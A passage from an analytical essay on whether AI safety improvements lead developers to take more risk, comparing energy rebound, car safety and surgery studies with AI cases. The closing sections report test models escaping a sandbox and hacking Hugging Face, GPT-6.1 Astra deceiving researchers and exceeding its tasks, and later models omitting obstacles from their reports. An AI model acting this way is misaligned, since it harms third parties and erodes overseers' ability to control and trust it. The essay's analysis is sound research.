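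Safety progress also makes the firms more likely to keep pace with safety rather than race. Either course is stable if neither firm gains by changing course alone. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, a the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and b the rate at which a rival's progress lowers it. If the risk per unit of time is the same at any distance above the safe level, keeping pace is stable when that risk is at least (1 − g)(a − b), and racing is stable when it is at most (1 − g)a.

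A joint technique can raise both g and a. With an invented risk of 0.9 and b = 1, the conditions give:

| Change | g | a | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 2 | Racing or keeping pace |
| Safety alone | 0.6 | 2 | Keeping pace only |
| Product value alone | 0.5 | 3 | Racing only |
| Both | 0.6 | 3 | Racing or keeping pace |

The safety improvement alone would have ruled out permanent racing, but the product improvement brings it back. Neither firm has taken more risk in response to the added safety, so no measure of risk compensation would include this harm.

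A rival's success can have a similar effect. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simplified race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. If a safety technique also gives one company a much better product, its rivals could become more inclined to take risks too.

Gan's calculations show how strong such pressures could be. His three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its computing on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under coordination. The inputs are assumptions rather than estimates, and the laboratories' objective leaves out income from customers, so the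 model has no equivalent of product quality.

Some safety work is less likely to lead developers to take more risk. Trammell recommends work that makes systems of medium capability safer, since laboratories will deploy these anyway, but does not do as much for the safety of far more capable systems. Modeling Cooperation likewise lists safety insights that do not scale with performance among those that reduce risk. It is unclear whether RLHF belongs in this category. Bai and colleagues found that it harmed performance less as models grew, which would encourage developers to build more capable systems. But RLHF relies on people's judgments of a model's answers, and people may be unable to judge the work of a much more capable system. A developer that understood this would have less reason to think RLHF made such a system safe enough to build.

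### Differences in beliefs and in preferences

Another commenter on Trammell's post questioned who the laboratory was supposed to represent, since its preferences aren't specific to AI developers and many safety researchers also hope for enormous benefits from AI. The commenter doubted that anyone could tell a laboratory's leaders from outside safety researchers by how they valued different combinations of safety and capability. The commenter thought the two groups disagreed mostly about how dangerous the systems are.

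The objection affects what it means for safety work to backfire. When S rises from 4 to 6 in the basic model, survival falls from 61% to 51%, but the laboratory's expected value rises from 2.4 to 3.1. A safety researcher who shared the laboratory's preferences and beliefs would welcome the change, and only someone who put more weight on survival would regret it.

Trammell replied that preferences do differ. He imagined two people who both hoped that technology would transform human life. One cared mainly about getting amazing results within a few decades, for people alive today, and the other cared about the whole long-term future. If he learned that one worked on capabilities and the other on safety, he thought he could guess which was which a fair bit better than chance. The commenter answered that this would be easy if the two described their values in their community's usual vocabulary,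 but hard if Trammell knew only how they ranked the outcomes. The commenter argued that even someone devoted to the long-term future should accept some risk from AI, because AI could help prevent other catastrophes.

Trammell agreed that beliefs might be the bigger difference, but thought the logic of compensation would often stay the same. If a laboratory always believes that twice as much safety work has been done as actually has, it chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 2, raising S from 4 to 6 lowers survival from 22% to 19%. The laboratory is much too bold at both levels of S, but more safety work still lowers survival, as before.

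Mistaken beliefs can also make safety work bad by the laboratory's own standards. Suppose the same laboratory starts with S = 1 but believes that S is 2. It deploys nothing, and the outcome is worth 2. Safety work then rises to S = 1.5, but the laboratory believes that S is 3, so it chooses C = 1 and expects a value of about 2.15. The true chance of survival is only 51%, and the expected value is 1.54. Everyone who shares the laboratory's preferences is worse off, so safety work can backfire even if the two groups want the same things.

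Jensen and colleagues model this kind of difference by defining a safety-conscious developer as one that believes safety is expensive to achieve. In their model, giving cheaper computing to a developer usually made a disaster less likely if that developer was much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but often made one more likely if it was only somewhat more so.

According to Trammell, compensation depends most on whether the laboratory misjudges how much a given piece of safety work has achieved. RLHF could easily cause such a mistake, because it improves the behaviour that developers see in ordinary conversation and may do much less about dangers that seldom appear there. Suppose RLHF raises S from 4 to 6, but the assistant behaves so well that the laboratory thinks S has reached 8. The laboratory chooses C = 6 instead of 4, and survival falls to 37% instead of 51%. Tests that corrected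 the laboratory's estimate would bring C back to 4 without making the system safer. For this reason, Trammell suggests evaluating models as an alternative to safety work where compensation is likely to be strong.

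## How have other fields separated a response to safety from a response to a better product?

Energy economists, road safety researchers and doctors have each found partial ways to tell what people were responding to when an improvement changed several things at once. An efficient refrigerator may also be bigger, antilock brakes change how a car handles, and keyhole surgery made gallbladder removal safer and much easier to recover from.

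### The refrigerator with an ice maker

Energy economists have their own version of the offset share. A more efficient appliance costs less to run, so people use it more and save less energy than an engineer would predict. The rebound effect is the percentage of the predicted saving lost in this way. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, give the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kWh of electricity a year. A more efficient one should use 10 kWh less, but if people's responses add back 1 kWh, the rebound is 10%.

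They distinguish two kinds of improvement that researchers often confuse. In a zero-cost breakthrough, a product becomes more efficient while its price and other features stay the same, so any extra use is a response to efficiency alone. In a policy-induced improvement, a government makes manufacturers raise efficiency, and the product usually changes in other ways too, such as in price, size, weight or capacity. For example, a refrigerator with an ice maker provides a different service from one without. If a household buys an efficient refrigerator that also makes ice, and its electricity use falls by less than an engineer predicted, the ice maker may be the reason.

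RLHF improved the answers as well as making them less harmful. An AI version of the zero-cost breakthrough would remove harmful replies and leave all other replies unchanged.

Real zero-cost breakthroughs are rare, so economists usually estimate their effect from fuel prices. The cost of driving a mile depends on the price of petrol and the car's efficiency. When only the petrol price changes, any change in driving is a response to cost, not to a different car. Economists express this response as an elasticity, the percentage change in use when the running cost rises by 1%. If the elasticity is −0.5, a 10% fall in running cost increases use by 5%, and the extra use cancels about half of the predicted energy saving. This is called direct rebound, and it covers only extra use of the efficient product. If drivers spend the money they save on a flight, the fuel for the flight counts as indirect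 rebound.

In the studies of rich countries that Gillingham and colleagues trust most, direct rebound is generally between 5% and 40%, and mostly between 5% and 25%. It varies with place and time. The price elasticity of petrol use in the United States was between −0.21 and −0.34 in the late 1970s, but between −0.03 and −0.08 in 2001–2006. Estimating rebound from price elasticities assumes that people respond to better efficiency as they would to cheaper fuel. Some evidence suggests that drivers respond less to efficiency, perhaps because they notice fuel prices more, while other studies have found an equal or larger response.

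Studies of real appliance replacements show how much changes other than efficiency can matter. In one field trial, households received efficient washing machines that were also larger and gentler on clothes. They washed slightly more, with an elasticity of −0.06, by putting more clothes in each load, which may have been a response to the larger drum rather than the lower running cost. In Mexico, a programme paid people to replace old appliances. Electricity use fell by only 7% after they replaced a refrigerator, and it rose after they replaced an air conditioner, which taken at face value is a rebound of more than 100%. But the new refrigerators may have been much larger and the new air conditioners quieter, and the payments left people with more money to spend.

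For a zero-cost breakthrough in energy efficiency, Gillingham and colleagues do not expect total rebound to exceed 60% in most cases. Their rough estimate includes 30 percentage points from consumers' direct and indirect responses, 25 from the fall in energy prices when demand drops, and 5 from economic growth. The last figure is the least certain. Energy use and efficiency both rose greatly over the past century, but so did incomes and the quality of what people use energy for. To isolate the effect of efficiency, researchers would need to know how much energy people would have used without the efficiency gains. The 2014 version of *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* makes this point under the heading "No Causality, No Rebound". Comparing growth in ChatGPT's users with improvements in its safety raises the same problem over a much shorter period.

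### Brakes that drivers can feel

Road safety researchers can compare measures that drivers notice with measures they don't. Drivers can feel better brakes and tyres on every trip and use them to go faster. Steel beams inside the doors help only in a crash, and most drivers don't know they are there. Evans found no case of road users responding measurably to a safety change they could not see.

Seat belts are an intermediate case, because drivers know about them but the car feels the same to drive. Evans found little evidence that drivers respond much to measures of this kind. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* likewise contrasts better brakes, which lead people to drive faster, with shatterproof windscreens, which do not. This is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's argument that drivers take less care once a crash would hurt them less. Evans suggests that people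 respond much more to how likely an unpleasant outcome is than to how bad it would be. He thinks the prospect of a $20 fine does more to control speed than the danger of dying does.

In one experiment, Evans and a colleague varied only a car's acceleration, by restricting it in some trials. Drivers waited in the car at a junction on private roads and indicated the last moment they would cross in front of an oncoming car. Full acceleration gave them an extra safety margin of 0.50 seconds, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up 74% of the extra margin. The drivers and the car were the same in both conditions, so differences between drivers or cars cannot explain the result.

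The best-known test on public roads used antilock brakes, which keep the wheels turning during hard braking so that the driver can still steer. One forecast was that fitting them to every car would cut severe crashes in Germany by 10 to 15%. *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that drivers in the early track tests braked from a speed the researchers had chosen. On the road, drivers choose their own speed and following distance.

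Researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. Drivers with antilock brakes had more accidents of some types and fewer of others, but about the same total as drivers without them. The researchers then studied acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports six ways in which drivers compensated, such as paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating the brakes in certain conditions. According to Evans, the extra accidents were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, so the brakes probably reduced harm, but by less than engineers had expected.

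Random assignment mattered because people who choose antilock brakes differ from people who don't. German insurers found more crashes among cars with the brakes, possibly because riskier drivers bought them. A survey by TRL, a British transport research organisation, found about 10% fewer accidents a year among drivers with antilock brakes. But those drivers were more likely to be middle-aged men, and their cars tended to have larger engines and cover more miles. We can't tell from either comparison how the brakes affected driving.

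Even random assignment could not separate drivers' response to the brakes' safety from their response to the way the brakes made the car handle. A driver might go faster because a crash seemed less likely or because the car had become more enjoyable to drive. The Munich study supports risk compensation through its evidence that some drivers felt safer and paid less attention, but its accident figures alone do not.

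Later American figures were also mixed. Kahane (1994), in *Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Antilock Brake Systems for Passenger Cars*, found that cars with antilock brakes had 27% fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, but 28% more fatal crashes in which the car ran off the road. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, later noted that the increase in single-vehicle crashes seemed to offset almost all of the benefit, and that some researchers attributed the increase to faster driving. Another possible cause is that drivers who can still steer during an emergency stop can also steer off the road, which would offset the safety gain even if no one chose to take more risk.

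Evans's feedback parameter, f, which is the offset share with its sign reversed, covers all of these cases whatever the cause. Evans thought most studies too uncertain to give an exact value, so he sorted them into ranges. For measures meant to improve safety, his examples include:

| Value of f | Effect on safety | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | Better than expected | The 1974 US speed limit, if it also slowed drivers on other roads (uncertain) |
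| About 0 | As expected | Beams in car doors, compulsory seat belts |
| Between −1 and 0 | Better, but less than expected | Studded tyres, antilock brakes |
| About −1 | No detectable change | Driver education, vehicle inspections, traffic signals |
| Below −1 | Worse than before | Painted crosswalks, green lights that blink before they change |

He used the same parameter for changes that should have made roads more dangerous. When Sweden and Iceland switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, safety experts expected more deaths in the short term, but deaths fell substantially. Small cars are another example. A driver in a crash between two small cars was 2.35 times as likely to suffer serious injury or death as a driver in a crash between two large ones. Yet relative to the number of cars registered, and allowing for drivers' ages, crashes between small cars caused 30% fewer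 injuries and deaths, because there were fewer of them. These cases are useful because a change that makes driving more dangerous without making it more attractive gives people only one obvious reason to take more care. (The comparison of small and large cars is less clear, since cautious people may prefer small cars.)

A single value of f can also hide differences between people. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* used national records from Israel and found that cars with certain safety systems had more speeding tickets. The association appeared only among drivers who also had parking tickets, which the researchers treated as a sign of a driver prone to breaking rules. Perhaps only these drivers responded to the added safety by speeding more, though drivers who already liked to speed might also have chosen cars with more equipment.

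### What the extra use is worth

If people travel more because roads are safer, a count of deaths includes the harm from the extra trips but not their benefits. Noland argues in *Behavioural and Analytical Considerations in Transport Safety Policy* that most offsetting is a trade between risk and mobility, and that Peltzman's talk of thrills and daredevils was unfortunate. A parent may let a teenager drive alone because the car is safer, or a commuter may switch from the bus to a car. Like the airline passengers in Trammell's example, these people respond to safety without being reckless.

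Noland draws a curve of the combinations of safety and mobility that current technology allows. Better technology moves the whole curve outwards. People could then keep their mobility the same and take the entire gain as safety, as an engineer would predict. They could also gain some of both, which Noland considers most likely, or travel so much more that total risk rises.

His approach suits a joint technique because a new technology can improve both safety and mobility. A wider traffic lane gives drivers more room to avoid each other, but it also allows faster trips, which encourages people to travel more. An observer cannot tell from the resulting combination of safety and mobility whether people travelled more because the road felt safer or because it was faster.

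Surveys can separate the two motives, at least as people report them. Noland cites studies that asked people to choose between imaginary routes with different risks and travel times. Because the researchers could vary risk while keeping time the same, they could estimate how much extra time people would accept for a safer trip. But people value mobility for more than the time it saves. Evans mentions an August survey in Kuwait that found 30% of people in cars had no destination and were driving to stay cool.

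Noland concludes that anyone judging a safety policy should count the added mobility as well as the change in risk. Gillingham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about energy. Someone who runs an efficient air conditioner for longer does so because the extra cooling is worth more to them than the electricity costs. This extra use, called rebound, is therefore usually a benefit, and becomes a net loss only if the harm to other people, such as pollution from a dirty power station, exceeds what the user gains. Gillingham and colleagues think governments often make people worse off by trying to suppress rebound, and that the aim should be to increase welfare rather than to minimise energy use.

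### Gallbladder surgery in Maryland

Keyhole surgery for gallstones is a closer parallel to RLHF than antilock brakes are, because it was clearly a better product as well as a safer one. It spread quickly from 1989. Soper (1992) reported that patients stayed in hospital for an average of one day after surgery and returned to work or full activity after eight days.

Steiner, Bass and colleagues (1994), in *Surgical rates and operative mortality for open and laparoscopic cholecystectomy in Maryland*, examined records from all 54 of the state's acute care hospitals. They counted keyhole and open gallbladder removals and the in-hospital deaths that followed.

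| | Before | 1992 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per 1,000 residents a year | 1.69 (1987–1989) | 2.17 | +28% |
| Deaths per 100 operations | 0.84 (1989) | 0.56 | −33% |
| Total deaths | | | No significant change |

These rates imply that the extra operations offset 57% of the safety gain from keyhole surgery. Before keyhole surgery, there were about 14.2 deaths a year per million residents. The lower death rate per operation would have reduced this to 9.5 if surgeons had performed the same number of operations, but they performed 28% more, so it fell only to 12.2. Operations would have had to increase by 50% to cancel the whole gain. The remaining fall of 14% may have been too small to detect among so few deaths, especially if the state's population was also growing.

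Even the 57% figure is right only if the operation became a third safer for the patients who would have had it anyway. Keyhole patients were younger than open-surgery patients and less likely to have an acutely inflamed gallbladder, so healthier patients may account for part of the improvement. If the original patients had continued to die at a rate of 0.84% and none of the additional patients had died, the average would still have fallen to 0.66% (0.84/1.28), about two thirds of the observed fall. Total deaths would have stayed the same, so there would have been no safety gain to offset.

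Steiner and colleagues did find much lower odds of death with keyhole surgery after adjusting for differences between patients, so the technique probably was safer. But another study suggests that the change in patients mattered a great deal. Chen, Daley and colleagues (1998), in *Growing use of laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, followed 43 hospitals for US military veterans from October 1991 to December 1993. The hospitals did more keyhole operations but no more gallbladder removals overall, and the patients coming in for surgery were no healthier than before. Keyhole patients had fewer complications, yet the rates of death and complications across all gallbladder operations did not change. However, these hospitals adopted the technique more slowly than others, so it had less chance to improve their overall rates.

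The extra operations in Maryland were risk compensation if patients or surgeons had decided against surgery because it was too dangerous. They met an existing need if people had been living with painful gallstones because they could not face a large wound and a long recovery. They were overuse if the patients would have been just as well off without surgery. An operation can be both risk compensation and overuse, since a surgeon may agree to an unnecessary operation because it has become safer.

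*Indications for and Outcomes of Cholecystectomy* (Shea, Berlin and colleagues, 1998) examined the records of five community hospitals. Operations rose from 1,611 in 1989 to 2,031 in 1993, and nearly all of the increase was among patients with uncomplicated disease. Emergencies therefore did not cause the growth, but any of the other three explanations could have. Uncomplicated gallstones can still hurt, so the additional operations were not necessarily needless.

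Much of the growth probably came from patients whose need for surgery had previously gone unmet. The average risk of death was already below 1%, while every patient could expect a shorter recovery. But the veterans' hospitals offered the same improvements and saw no growth. Chen and colleagues suggest that their patients, organisation and financing may have made the difference. If so, the growth elsewhere depended partly on who paid for the operations and who was paid. To settle the question, researchers would need to know why patients had not had surgery earlier and how they felt afterwards, which they can't learn from counts of operations and deaths.

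### Applying these methods to AI

The comparison between brakes and door beams suggests studying AI safety measures that users notice, such as training that makes an assistant more polite, separately from those they don't, such as a filter that blocks instructions for making weapons. If use grows after a developer quietly adds the filter, users are not responding to the added safety. But the filter may still lead the developer to release a stronger model.

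A larger response to politeness would not show that users compensate for risk either, because people like politeness for its own sake. Brakes raise a milder version of this problem, since drivers may enjoy better handling. Seat belts avoid it because they make a car safer without making it more pleasant to drive, but few AI safety measures improve safety alone.

A developer could instead follow the Munich study and randomly give users one of two versions of an assistant. The versions would have to differ only in safety, but safety training can also change the tone of ordinary answers or make the assistant refuse harmless requests. A separate filter changes less, but users are unlikely to notice it. The developer could therefore give everyone the filter and tell only a random half about it. Any difference in use would then come from what people believed about safety, unless the announcement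 also worked as an advertisement.

None of these experiments would show how the developer responds. A taxi company can give different brakes to different drivers, but a developer usually makes one decision about whether to release a model, and only a few companies make the most capable models. Legal liability may be the closest AI equivalent to the price of petrol, which changes the cost of driving without changing the car. If a court ruling made developers pay for more of the harm their models cause, the cost of risk would rise while the models stayed the same.

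Surveys like the ones Noland cites would be easier to adapt. Researchers could ask banks to choose between imaginary chatbots that differ in price, quality and how often they insult customers. This could separate banks' interest in safety from their interest in good answers, though not from their interest in politeness. Banks may also choose differently in a survey than they would when buying.

The added use and the added harm can be valued separately, without explaining why use grew. In the running example, the extra million conversations add 400 harmful replies. Suppose each extra conversation is worth 10 cents to the user, or $100,000 in total. The growth is worthwhile only if a harmful reply does less than $250 of damage on average, but the offset share is 67% either way.

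Both numbers are hard to estimate for AI. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so their spending is a poor measure of what a conversation is worth to them. They may also misjudge its value. Some users liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, just as a patient may be pleased with an unnecessary operation. Damage is even harder to estimate when it falls on people who never used the assistant, such as fraud victims. If the added use brings even a small chance of a catastrophe, the calculation depends almost entirely on that chance and on how bad the catastrophe would be, and no one can learn either from past use.

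## Do AI developers behave as risk compensation theory predicts?

RLHF alone can't show whether AI developers behave as risk compensation theory predicts, because either risk compensation or ordinary demand could explain the growth that followed it. If ChatGPT's growth confirmed the theory regardless of its cause, every popular product would confirm it too, and the theory could never be proved wrong.

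Research on seat belts could have proved the theory wrong, because drivers might have put them on and driven exactly as before. Cohen and Einav found roughly that. A fair test on AI developers needs a safety improvement that, like seat belts, gives customers no reason to use the product more.

### A test with three kinds of improvement

A filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons is close to a pure safeguard, which improves safety without attracting customers. Almost nobody chooses an assistant because it refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, and a biologist may like it less if the filter also blocks legitimate questions. A lower price or a faster reply is a pure product improvement, since it attracts customers without making any conversation safer. Joint techniques such as RLHF make conversations safer and also attract customers.

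After each kind of improvement, an observer can check whether the developer releases models sooner, how capable its next model is, and how much autonomy it allows its models.

| What improves | If developers respond to risk | If they respond only to product value |
|---|---|---|
| Pure safeguard | Earlier releases, more capable models, more autonomy | No change |
| Joint technique | Growth in all three, from safety and demand | Growth in all three, from demand |
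| Pure product improvement | Growth from demand | Growth from demand |

The two accounts disagree clearly only about the pure safeguard. Product improvements still help the test by showing how much growth demand can produce without any gain in safety. Suppose the number of tasks a developer lets its agents do unsupervised grows by 10% after a price cut, and by 25% after a joint technique that customers value just as much. Safety may explain the other 15 percentage points. If a pure safeguard that reduces risk by the same amount also brings growth of about 15%, that supports this explanation. If it brings none, the safety gain either had no effect or mattered only in combination with the better product.

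A lack of growth after a pure safeguard would not always refute the theory. In Trammell's model, a developer that isn't holding back has no restraint to relax, so a defender of the theory could explain away any failed prediction by saying the developer wasn't holding back. To rule this out, an observer has to establish, before the safeguard arrives, that the developer is holding something back. A public announcement that the developer has delayed a model for safety reasons would be sufficient evidence.

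Developers also choose when to add safeguards, so a model released with a new filter might have come out without it.

Time lags make the test harder. If a developer adds a filter in March and therefore starts to train a stronger model in April, the model may not come out until December. An observer in June will conclude that the developer did not respond. By December the stronger model will be out, but nine months of better training methods and new rivals could also explain it. Developers can change a model's permissions within days, so a quick response should show up in autonomy before capability.

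Developers' stated reasons are weak evidence on their own, because a company has a motive to mention safety whatever it does. It can attribute a delay to safety when the product was poor, or say it released a model because the safeguards were ready when it was trying to launch before a rival. Such statements are stronger evidence if the company made them before the decision, if acting on them went against its commercial interests, or if they set a condition that outsiders can check.

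### An experiment that changed only the risk

The race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* avoids most of these problems, because the researchers varied the danger of the unsafe option while keeping its rewards the same. They recruited people online and paired them, with each player representing a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of game money, worth £2.

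A winner who had chosen the unsafe option could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. If people compensate for risk, they should choose the unsafe option more often when the maximum is lower.

The table shows the averages for 338 participants from the second round onwards. The last column is the product of the other two and gives the risk a player with average habits would face after winning.

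| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Risk of a setback after winning |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56.4% | 51% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 33% |
| 10% | 64.0% | 6% |

The researchers found no difference in their planned comparison of the 60% and 90% groups. Players in the 60% group could have brought their risk back up to 51% by choosing the unsafe option 85% of the time, but they chose it about as often as players who faced the higher maximum.

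The researchers added the 10% group after the first results surprised them. Its members chose the unsafe option about 8 percentage points more often than the others (roughly a third of a standard deviation). These extra unsafe choices offset only 3% of the expected fall in risk relative to the 60% group. Players could have offset at most 16%, however, because even someone who always chose the unsafe option would have faced a risk of only 10%.

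Even this small response may have another cause. The 10% group took part between November 2024 and July 2025, after the others, and 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

Players paid much more attention to each other. The odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. The rules help explain this, since a tiny lead was enough to win. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe move in nine rounds wins the race, and with a maximum risk of 90%, that move carries only a 10% chance of a setback. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain, as it was barely significant in one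 version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). The researchers had not planned to test either effect before they saw the data.

If AI companies behave like these players, a rival's launch will weaken a developer's caution more than a new safety technique will. But the players risked a few pounds of their own winnings and couldn't hurt anyone else. An AI company has far more to lose, yet much of the harm from its models would fall on other people, so it could respond to risk either more strongly or less strongly than the players did.

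### Developers of AI agents at IBM

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM about how they deal with risk. The developers worked on agents, which are AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. Each developer ranked five risks relevant to their product, explained the order, and then described what their team had done about one risk it had tried to reduce.

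Fourteen developers prioritized risks that would make the agent do its task badly, and 13 prioritized risks that would put users off. Twelve worried about serious failures in live use, and 11 about breaking regulations. The developers focused much less on broader harms, such as job losses. Much of their safety work therefore had product value too. A developer whose agent handled bank transactions said that showing users what information the agent had relied on was a way to gain and keep their trust.

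The developers also restricted their agents. Fifteen made them less adaptable, for example by fixing the steps in advance, and eight limited which tools an agent could use or how. Seven required a person to approve or revise the agent's actions, and five gave it easier goals. One developer complained that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". But a less adaptable agent is also more predictable, which customers like, so this apparent restraint may also have improved the product.

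Many of the developers said reliable controls for agents did not exist yet. Risk compensation theory predicts that developers will loosen their limits on agents once such controls exist. The interviews can't show whether they will, because Lee and colleagues spoke to each developer once and did not follow the products over time.

The researchers found that fourteen developers judged a risk partly by how robust their system seemed, and tended to give the risk lower priority when they trusted the system. One worried less about an agent calling the wrong tools, partly because agents built on larger models "don't hallucinate anymore". This is closer to what Trammell calls crowding out than to risk compensation, because the developer had become less inclined to do safety work but had not necessarily built anything more ambitious.

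All 35 people worked for one company and had experience of dealing with these risks, so they may be more careful than most. They were also describing their own conduct. Choosing which tools an IBM agent may use is also very different from a company's choice of whether to train a stronger model.

### Fewer permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's behalf. By default, it asked for permission before nearly every change. In October 2025, Anthropic added a sandbox, which lets the agent change files only in certain folders and connect only to approved servers. The agent can work within these limits without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) says the sandbox makes Claude Code both more secure and more autonomous, and reports that it cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use.

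This sequence fits the theory well. Users presumably disliked the prompts from the start, and Anthropic could have dropped them at any time, but it dropped most of them only once the sandbox had limited the damage that an unapproved command could do. RLHF is different because better answers would have attracted users even if the assistant had become no safer. A sandbox doesn't make Claude a better programmer, and it appeals to users mostly because they can supervise Claude less. That convenience depends on the added safety, so the extra autonomy counts as risk compensation by the mechanism criterion.

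The offset may still be small. Suppose 10 of an agent's commands would do damage and users catch half of them, so 5 get through. If a sandbox stops 9 of the 10 and users still check everything, they catch the remaining command half the time, so an average of 0.5 get through. If they stop checking, 1 gets through. The number of harmful commands that get through then falls by 4 instead of 4.5, so the offset share is 11%.

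It could even be negative. Anthropic argues that constant requests for approval cause "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" without paying much attention. If so, most of the old requests gave little protection, and people may read the few that remain more carefully. The 84% figure can't settle this, because it measures how many requests disappeared, not how much harm the change prevented or caused.

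Anthropic has also loosened limits on Claude inside the company. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Anthropic now routinely gives Claude a level of internal access that it would have rejected a year earlier, because safeguards and training have made failures less likely and because agents can do more valuable work. The first reason is risk compensation, and the second is ordinary demand.

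### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a sandbox and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then found early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected systems without human help.

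OpenAI slowed down in response. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company wrote that stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored. Fortune (2026) reported that work on products for customers had continued, and that outside experts estimated the computing cost of investigating the break-in at $4 million to $15 million.

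*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the large training run restarted on 28 August, after OpenAI had put new safety and security requirements in place. The new safeguards included isolating training computers from the internet and monitoring models for unauthorised actions during training. Customers would hardly notice either measure, so these were close to pure safeguards. OpenAI had also announced the pause before ending it, so its restraint was already on record. Customers wanted better models throughout, so their demand can't explain why OpenAI stopped. The pause is better evidence of a developer responding to risk than anything in the history of RLHF.

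How much of the safety gain OpenAI used up depends on the starting point. In mid-August the run was on hold, and restarting it added risk that the new safeguards had made acceptable. But in June, before the break-in, OpenAI had been training its models under looser controls. Compared with June, it was doing similar work with better protection, so it may have kept most of the gain. In July, OpenAI raised its estimate of the danger. It did less training when it learned that training was riskier than it had thought, and more when it believed the risk had fallen. Both responses fit the theory, even if the total risk fell between June and September.

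Even without the safeguards, OpenAI might have restarted the run after a few more weeks, as attention faded and rivals caught up.

OpenAI's rules make this kind of response a matter of policy. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI should halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a matching standard, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). Progress on capability then depends on progress on safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects this to become more common, writing in a post quoted by SmarterX, "We expect confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress." Faster safety research would then directly speed up capability growth, though it would not necessarily cause more harm, as with the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model that keep pace with a rising safe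 level.

### Astra and its successors

OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, and began to release it two days later as GPT-6 Astra. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI expected its safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend", and warned that they would sometimes stop legitimate work, including some unrelated to security. It planned to adjust the safeguards over time to reduce interruptions and widen access.

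Later that month OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was expected to be especially good at handling tasks without human help. In internal tests, however, the model tried to deceive the company's researchers and took actions beyond the tasks they had given it.

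OpenAI held back only briefly. By 27 October it had released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that operates desktop software, to all users on its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans, at half the price of the previous Terra model. Terra also meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and, as Help Net Security reports, keeps the protections that OpenAI built for Astra. Millions of people could potentially use it less than two months after OpenAI first placed any model at the Critical level. Reusing Astra's protections may have made OpenAI comfortable with such a wide release, but halving the price would attract customers even if neither they nor OpenAI had ever thought about safety.

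GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, together with a lighter model called GPT-6.2 Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes the new Astra as much better at attacking software. In OpenAI's test on recently disclosed browser flaws, it ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI also tightened the default limits so much that, by its own account, both new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

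The new Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public at its "High" level for self-improvement, the ability to help improve AI systems. Before OpenAI let its own staff use the model more widely, it improved the isolation of its research systems and built Control Room, a central system that monitors models and can stop them. As in August, the company added safeguards that customers don't see and then allowed more use. The public release is harder to interpret because OpenAI changed the safeguards, improved the model's professional work and cut its price for developers by 20% at the same time.

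Some results had become worse. When reporting on their work, both new models more often left out obstacles they had met, and in early tests they were easier than GPT-6 Astra to persuade to break their rules. OpenAI adjusted when the models refuse requests and said it was investigating the omissions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it communicated its work to users. GPT-6.2 may well have been better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, but OpenAI still released it with a similar known weakness, days before its rival Anthropic was due to list on the stock market.

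### Are developers still barely restrained?

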